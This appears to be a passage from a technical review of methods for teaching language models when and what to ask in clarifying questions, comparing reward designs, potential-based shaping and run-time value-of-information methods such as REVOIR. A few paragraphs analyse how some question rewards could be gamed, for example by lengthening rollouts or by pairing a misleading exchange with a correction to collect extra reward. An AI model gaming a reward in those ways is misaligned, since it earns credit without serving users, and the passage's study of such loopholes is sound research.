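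In one ablation, Deng and colleagues rewarded only the goal's probability after the exchange, without subtracting its earlier probability, and success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%. This drop is puzzling because the algorithm compares several questions from the same point in a conversation, so the subtracted number is the same for all of them and cancels out of the advantage. The difference must have another cause, such as how this version scored a decision not to ask, or chance. Success was similarly low, at 13.2%, when they rewarded questions that a language model judged to be good.

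### Deciding in advance what is worth asking

CLARITI bases its reward on which missing facts usually matter. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from reports of software problems, which lowered a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated how strongly each kind of information was associated with success. Error messages and similar details had the largest estimated effect (0.18), followed by details of how to fix the problem (0.10) and a description of the expected behaviour (0.06), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

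CLARITI's reward favours questions about the more valuable kinds of information and questions that a user could plausibly answer, judged by whether the answer appears in the original report. A question about a program's internal state may be highly relevant, but most users couldn't answer it. The trained 8-billion-parameter model asked 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and the coding agent succeeded about equally often with either model's questions (around 37%).

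This reward doesn't drift during training because the researchers measured the weights beforehand. But the weights are averages, so CLARITI can reward a question that changes no decision. For example, it may reward asking for an error message because error messages usually help, even when the cause of the problem is obvious.

The training method that accompanies AskBench replaces general weights with a separate checklist for each task. This should be more precise, but Li, Wu and Meng object that writing a checklist for every task doesn't scale. Whoever writes the checklist also has to know which facts would change the answer.

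In collaborative self-play, which Berant and colleagues introduced in December 2025, the prompt states the penalty for each question, and the model learns to balance it against the accuracy of the final answer. In the two-office example, a model that is 80% sure should ask when the penalty is 0.1 and guess when it is 0.3. The same trained model could therefore serve both patient and impatient users. Because good questions earn no special reward, the model has no bonus to exploit, but as in ordinary outcome training, it still has to discover which questions improve the answer.

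On the financial questions, a Gemma 2 model trained this way asked for clarification on about 43% of ambiguous requests and 21% of clear ones. The CIGAsk version of Gemma 2 asked more often when requests were ambiguous and less often when they were clear, but the tests differed, and the right rate of asking for a model that adjusts to a stated penalty depends on that penalty.

Other methods change the training data or the algorithm as well as the reward. SpeakRL rewards agents for asking suitable clarifying questions during a task. Learn2Ask derives its rewards from recorded conversations with experts, so it doesn't need a simulated user. Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample conversations, with more weight on those with higher scores.

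### Shaping a reward without changing the best policy

Researchers have long known a way to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this holds for potential-based shaping, where the added reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ is any measure of how promising a situation is, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the potential must be zero when a task ends.

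In the Cambridge case, if the potential is the probability of the right office and there is no discounting, the potential starts at 0.5. If the assistant asks, the potential rises to 1 when the reply arrives, which adds 0.5 to the reward. It falls to zero when the assistant delivers the report, which subtracts 1, for a total of −0.5. If the assistant guesses, the potential falls from 0.5 to zero, and the total is again −0.5. The question gets credit as soon as the reply arrives, but the shaping gives asking no overall advantage.

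The final deduction is essential because, without it, asking would earn an extra 0.5 and guessing would not. Asking would then seem worthwhile at any penalty below 1, even though the answer is worth only 0.5.

This guarantee also limits how much shaping can help a policy gradient. If the added reward has the same average total under every policy, it doesn't change the exact gradient. In the two-office example, a model that ignored replies would take just as long to learn to ask. Under GRPO in its usual form, the total added reward is the same for every rollout in the group, so it cancels out. Potential-based shaping can still help PPO if the value function hasn't yet learned that a reply is useful. But an added reward that encourages asking before the model can use the answers has to change the training objective, at least temporarily.

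None of the question rewards above has this guarantee, for different reasons.

| Design | What it needs in training | Does the scoring change with the model? | Why the guarantee doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Correct answers and ambiguity labels | No | The ambiguity bonus changes the total, and the information reward has no final deduction |
| AREW | Labels for turns, and correct answers for the belief labels | Partly | It changes the update directly, so the update no longer follows the reward's gradient |
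| IGPO | Correct answers | Yes | No final deduction |
| InfoPO | Final scores | Yes | It rewards changed actions, which need not add up to any measure of progress |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | Written goals | Yes | No reward for completing the task |
| CLARITI | Weights and complete reports | No | It rewards qualities of the questions themselves |
| AskBench training | A checklist for each task | No | It rewards covering the checklist |

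Collaborative self-play doesn't need the guarantee, because the penalty for asking is part of the intended objective.

Some of the designs without a guarantee are easier to exploit than others. IGPO's rewards for each turn largely add up to the model's final confidence in the correct answer minus its initial confidence. Asking the same question twice therefore earns little, and losing confidence and then regaining it earns nothing overall. InfoPO's reward is positive on average whenever replies affect the next action, so the total can keep growing as the conversation continues. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer rollouts.

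CIGAsk's limits on the information reward create a smaller loophole. If a misleading reply lowers the log probability of the correct answer by 2, the question loses only 0.5 before scaling. A later question that corrects the mistake can gain the full 2. Together, the two exchanges leave the log probability unchanged but earn a reward of 1.5, or 0.45 after scaling by 0.3. CIGAsk's comparison between questions makes this loophole harder to exploit, and there is no sign in the results that the model exploited it.

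A designer could keep the guarantee by basing the potential on the agent's beliefs. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that did this for planning in POMDPs. CURIO, a 2025 method for personalised conversations, also uses a potential based on beliefs, but according to Zou and colleagues it assumes a finite list of everything the user might want. Such a list is easy to write for two offices but not for most requests.

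## Computing the value of a question before asking

Rewarding good questions in training requires someone to supply goals, labels or checklists in advance. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and have a program calculate, at each turn, whether a question is worth asking. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), an early version of this idea, ranked clarifying questions with a neural network that estimated how likely each answer was and how much more complete that answer would make the user's post. A language model can now make such estimates when prompted, without special training.

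### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who objected to asking until uncertainty falls below a fixed threshold, built a method called REVOIR that estimates the value of information instead. One language model does all the estimating. When REVOIR answers factual questions, each turn has five steps:

1. The model lists five things the user might mean.
2. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
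3. It writes an answer and judges how well that answer would serve each possible intent. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
4. It writes five candidate questions. For each question and each intent, it imagines the user's reply, revises the weights, writes a new answer and judges that.
5. The program subtracts the user's effort and asks the best question only if doing so beats acting now.

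The value of asking question $q$ is therefore roughly

$$V_{\text{ask}}(q)=\sum_n w_n\big[V_{\text{act}}(b_{q,n})-C_{q,n}\big],$$

where $w_n$ is the weight of intent $n$, $b_{q,n}$ is the set of weights after the reply that a user with that intent would give, and $C_{q,n}$ is the penalty for the exchange. In the two-office example, this reduces to the earlier comparison between guessing and asking.

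In the factual test, the penalty depends on how many words the user is willing to read and write per message. Messages within that limit carry no penalty, so REVOIR stops asking short questions only when it predicts that another one won't improve the answer.

### Ambiguous questions and breakfast

The factual test, CondAmbigQA, contains ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which exists in several versions. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with one version in mind and also scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B. ReAct is a standard agent that writes a thought before each action and decides whether to ask. REIGN is the same program as REVOIR except that it maximises information gain. The tight limit allows the assistant 100 words and the user 50, and the loose limit allows four times as many.

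| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| REIGN, tight limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, loose limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, tight limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, loose limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
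| ReAct, told the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR clearly makes better use of questions than REIGN, but its advantage over ReAct is small here. With an intermediate limit, it asked about as many questions as ReAct (4.0) and scored 0.544 to ReAct's 0.541. The scoring model agreed with human preferences on only 41 of 57 pairs of answers, so a difference this small is weak evidence of a real advantage. The advantage was larger with GPT-5.4-mini, because ReAct asked very few questions and gave worse answers.

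In the second test, ADAPT, an assistant cooks breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The score is the share of preferences the meal satisfies. The main competing method is ReflectionDPO, a policy that Patel and colleagues fine-tuned to ask useful questions. All the assistants use Llama 3.1 70B, and the table shows results for users who did not appear in the training data or examples.

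| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| ReflectionDPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other users' profiles as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users who appeared in the training data or examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and ReflectionDPO 44.1%. But REVOIR's prompt included the user's own profile among the examples, so 56.0% is the fairer figure.

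REVOIR did better than ReAct without asking more questions, and much of the improvement seems to come from how it represented the user's preferences. One version weighed six complete preference profiles against each other, and without examples it satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct. The version in the table estimated 16 preferences separately, and its prompt named categories to consider, such as drinks, toppings and dietary restrictions. Both versions compared asking with acting in essentially the same way, so a good list of what might matter seems to have contributed at least as much as the calculation.

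The comparison with ReflectionDPO also provides little evidence about policy gradients, because ReflectionDPO learns from preferred and rejected actions. An adapted version scored 0.45 on the factual questions, worse than answering without asking anything. Neither test included a policy trained with PPO or GRPO on final outcomes.

### When users can correct the answer

In one version of the factual test, the user can reject a wrong answer and explain what they meant. Acting then also provides information, and REVOIR estimates its value as

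$$V_{\text{act}}\approx R+(1-w_{\max})(R'-C),$$

where $R$ is the value of the answer as it stands, $w_{\max}$ is the weight of the likeliest intent, $R'$ is the value of a second answer after a correction, and $C$ is the penalty for the correction. If a correction loses 0.3, as in the earlier example, and the English office has a weight of 0.8, acting is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, which beats asking at 0.9.

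With the loose limit, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6, and users added 1.3 corrections. With the tight limit, the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. ReAct was told that it could answer sooner and learn from corrections, but with Llama 3.1 8B it asked more questions than before. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions under every method except REIGN.

REVOIR's formula can overestimate the value of acting because it assumes that the chance of a correction depends only on the weights, not on the answer. Suppose the two offices are equally likely and the assistant could write a general report worth 0.6 to either kind of user. Asking first is worth 0.9, but the formula values acting at 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.95, so the assistant would act. The user would actually either accept the report, for 0.6, or correct it and end up with 0.7. Some of the shift from questions to corrections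 may come from this error.

A short paragraph is also unusually easy to correct. Gulati and colleagues found that agents had to learn the goal early in short tool-using tasks. They explain that choosing the wrong tools in the first few actions wastes most of the run. Acting first is a good way to find out what the user wants only if the user can see the mistake early and the agent can undo it.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

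Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether more reasoning leads a model to notice ambiguity and ask about it. They ran GPT-5.4-mini as a ReAct agent at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. All three are small, fast models, and the study did not include their developers' strongest ones.

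The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask. This would make sense if the models had learned to reason from problems that included all the necessary information, but the study did not examine their training. The agents also had instructions to ask only if a clarification would help substantially.

Asking less may not always have been a mistake. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering directly than any interactive method. It answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions. Covering every interpretation worked well because the scoring did not penalise length.

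### Choosing questions by information gain

Earlier run-time methods mostly chose the question that would reduce uncertainty most. In *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a model list possible answers to a puzzle, propose questions, and sort the possibilities by whether each would make the reply yes or no. The program repeats this for imagined follow-up questions, up to three steps ahead, and favours questions that keep splitting the possibilities evenly. Across five models and five datasets, the method raised success rates by an average of 38.1% relative to simply prompting the model. GPT-4's success at diagnosing technical faults rose from 43.7% to 67.3% when it had a list of the possible faults.

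Information gain works well in these tests because the task is to identify the hidden item. Any answer that narrows the list brings the agent closer to success, so the tests have no informative but useless questions, such as one about the user's department.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to computing the value of information. Its program, SAGE-Agent, looks at the blanks in a command that an agent is about to send to a tool, such as the date in a hotel booking. If a blank has ten permitted values, SAGE-Agent gives each a probability of one in ten. A question's value is the expected rise in the probability of the most likely complete command, minus a penalty for asking about the same blank again.

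On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of commands right and asked 1.4 questions per task. The best alternative got 55.7% right with 2.6 questions. But SAGE-Agent also asked 1.1 questions per task when the request contained everything it needed. The penalty applies only to repeated questions about the same blank. The calculation also treats every wrong command as equally bad, whether it books the wrong date or deletes the wrong file.

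*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the stakes when calculating what a question is worth. In one test, the same agent plays a guessing game about animals, where a correct guess is worth 1 point, and diagnoses patients, where a correct diagnosis is worth 10. As in REVOIR, the agent asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a stated penalty. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. This makes it more practical than a confidence threshold, which somebody has to adjust whenever the task or the penalty for asking changes.

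### What can go wrong

The calculation takes computing time. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per factual question, depending on the word limit, compared with 2,600 for ReAct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the user's effort matters more, which is reasonable if the alternative is an hour spent on the wrong report. However, REVOIR also has to estimate the result of acting on each imagined reply. It can write out a short answer for each one, but writing a 20-page report each time would be impractical. In the kitchen task, the model had to predict the outcome of a whole cooking plan, and any error in that prediction affects the estimated value of the question.

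The weights are also rough. If the model scores one intent 10 and four others 1 each, the first gets a weight of only 71%, even if the model is nearly certain of it. This encourages needless questions. Leaving out the right intent has the opposite effect. If all five guesses involve the English office, asking "Which Cambridge?" appears worthless.

REVOIR also depends on predicting what users will say. In one test, the simulated user responded to 20% of clarification attempts with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's own model of the user did not account for. REVOIR still gave the best answers of the methods tested when the first answer was final, and this was also true for Llama 3.1 8B at higher rates of such replies. However, these replies only withheld information, and a confident but wrong reply could do more harm. REVOIR has also not been tested with real users.

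A more basic weakness is that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would never ask in the currency example, where two answers were useful only together. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) points out that an exact calculation must consider every possible sequence of observations. With five questions and five imagined replies, REVOIR considers 25 exchanges per turn. Looking two questions ahead would require 625 sequences, and three would require 15,625.

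Looking only one step ahead may have done little harm in the kitchen, because each preference counts separately and one answer can improve the score by itself. Hu and colleagues also found that it worked well in their puzzles. Their deeper searches average over the possible follow-up questions instead of assuming that the agent will ask the best one. This undervalues a first question that is useful only with one particular follow-up.

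### What the model already knows

REVOIR and ReAct use the same network. Therefore, when a program prompts it one step at a time, a model that asks few or poor questions on its own can often list what the user might mean, predict the replies and judge which answer would serve each intent. It has much of the knowledge needed to value a question but does not reliably use it unprompted.

We would expect this from an objective failure, since a model that never earned reward by asking has had no reason to combine these abilities. It also fits a learning failure, if useful questions were too rare in the rollouts for training to reinforce them. We cannot use run-time methods to tell these explanations apart, because they leave both the reward and the training unchanged. Their results do make it less likely that models ask badly simply because they cannot predict what an answer would change. The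 failure of complete preference profiles in the kitchen suggests that these predictions are less reliable when there are many possibilities.

### Training the calculation back into the model

If the calculation makes better decisions than the model does, a developer could train the model to copy those decisions and avoid repeating the calculation in every conversation. AssistanceZero did something similar in Minecraft by training its network to imitate moves chosen by search.

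In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a small program that tracks probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The three tasks were working out hidden logic circuits, recommending a film after ten comparisons, and guessing a secret word. The model learned from the program's example games, without a policy gradient.

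| Measure | Before training | Copying questions and decisions | Also copying written beliefs | The program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fully solved | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Copying the questions was enough for the circuits, where each answer reveals part of the solution. In the other two puzzles, the model also had to learn to write down what it had inferred so far. The film model that had copied only questions and decisions made barely better recommendations when it was given the program's own questions. But an ideal calculation, applied to the answers from the model's own questions, produced much better recommendations. The model had been collecting useful information that it could not use, as in the reinforcement learning runs of Zou and colleagues, which included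 a similar film task.

The quality of the example questions mattered too. On the circuits, models that imitated questions chosen for information gain had a success rate 42 percentage points higher than models that imitated random ones. Imitating a much larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, left the success rate close to zero.

The Llama model learned which question to ask, but not whether to ask. Suri and colleagues trained that decision with GRPO, using the same certainty estimates as SAGE-Agent. Their reward gives more weight to a correct command when the agent has good reason to be certain, and to a correct question when it does not. This raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy at choosing between asking, acting, answering and declining from 36.5% to 65.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the weighting reached 45.1%. However, these results are the best of three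 runs. The training data also labels the right choice and no user ever replies, so the model learned to recognise when a question is appropriate but not what to do with the answer.

The clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained receives replies, but its reward depends on neither the final result nor the user's time. A model trained to copy REVOIR's choices could in principle learn to weigh the result against the user's time, but it would also learn REVOIR's mistakes.

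Such training may also have to cover each kind of task separately. When Li, Chang and Garcia trained the model on two of their puzzles and tested it on the third, it did no better than before training, and in one case did worse.
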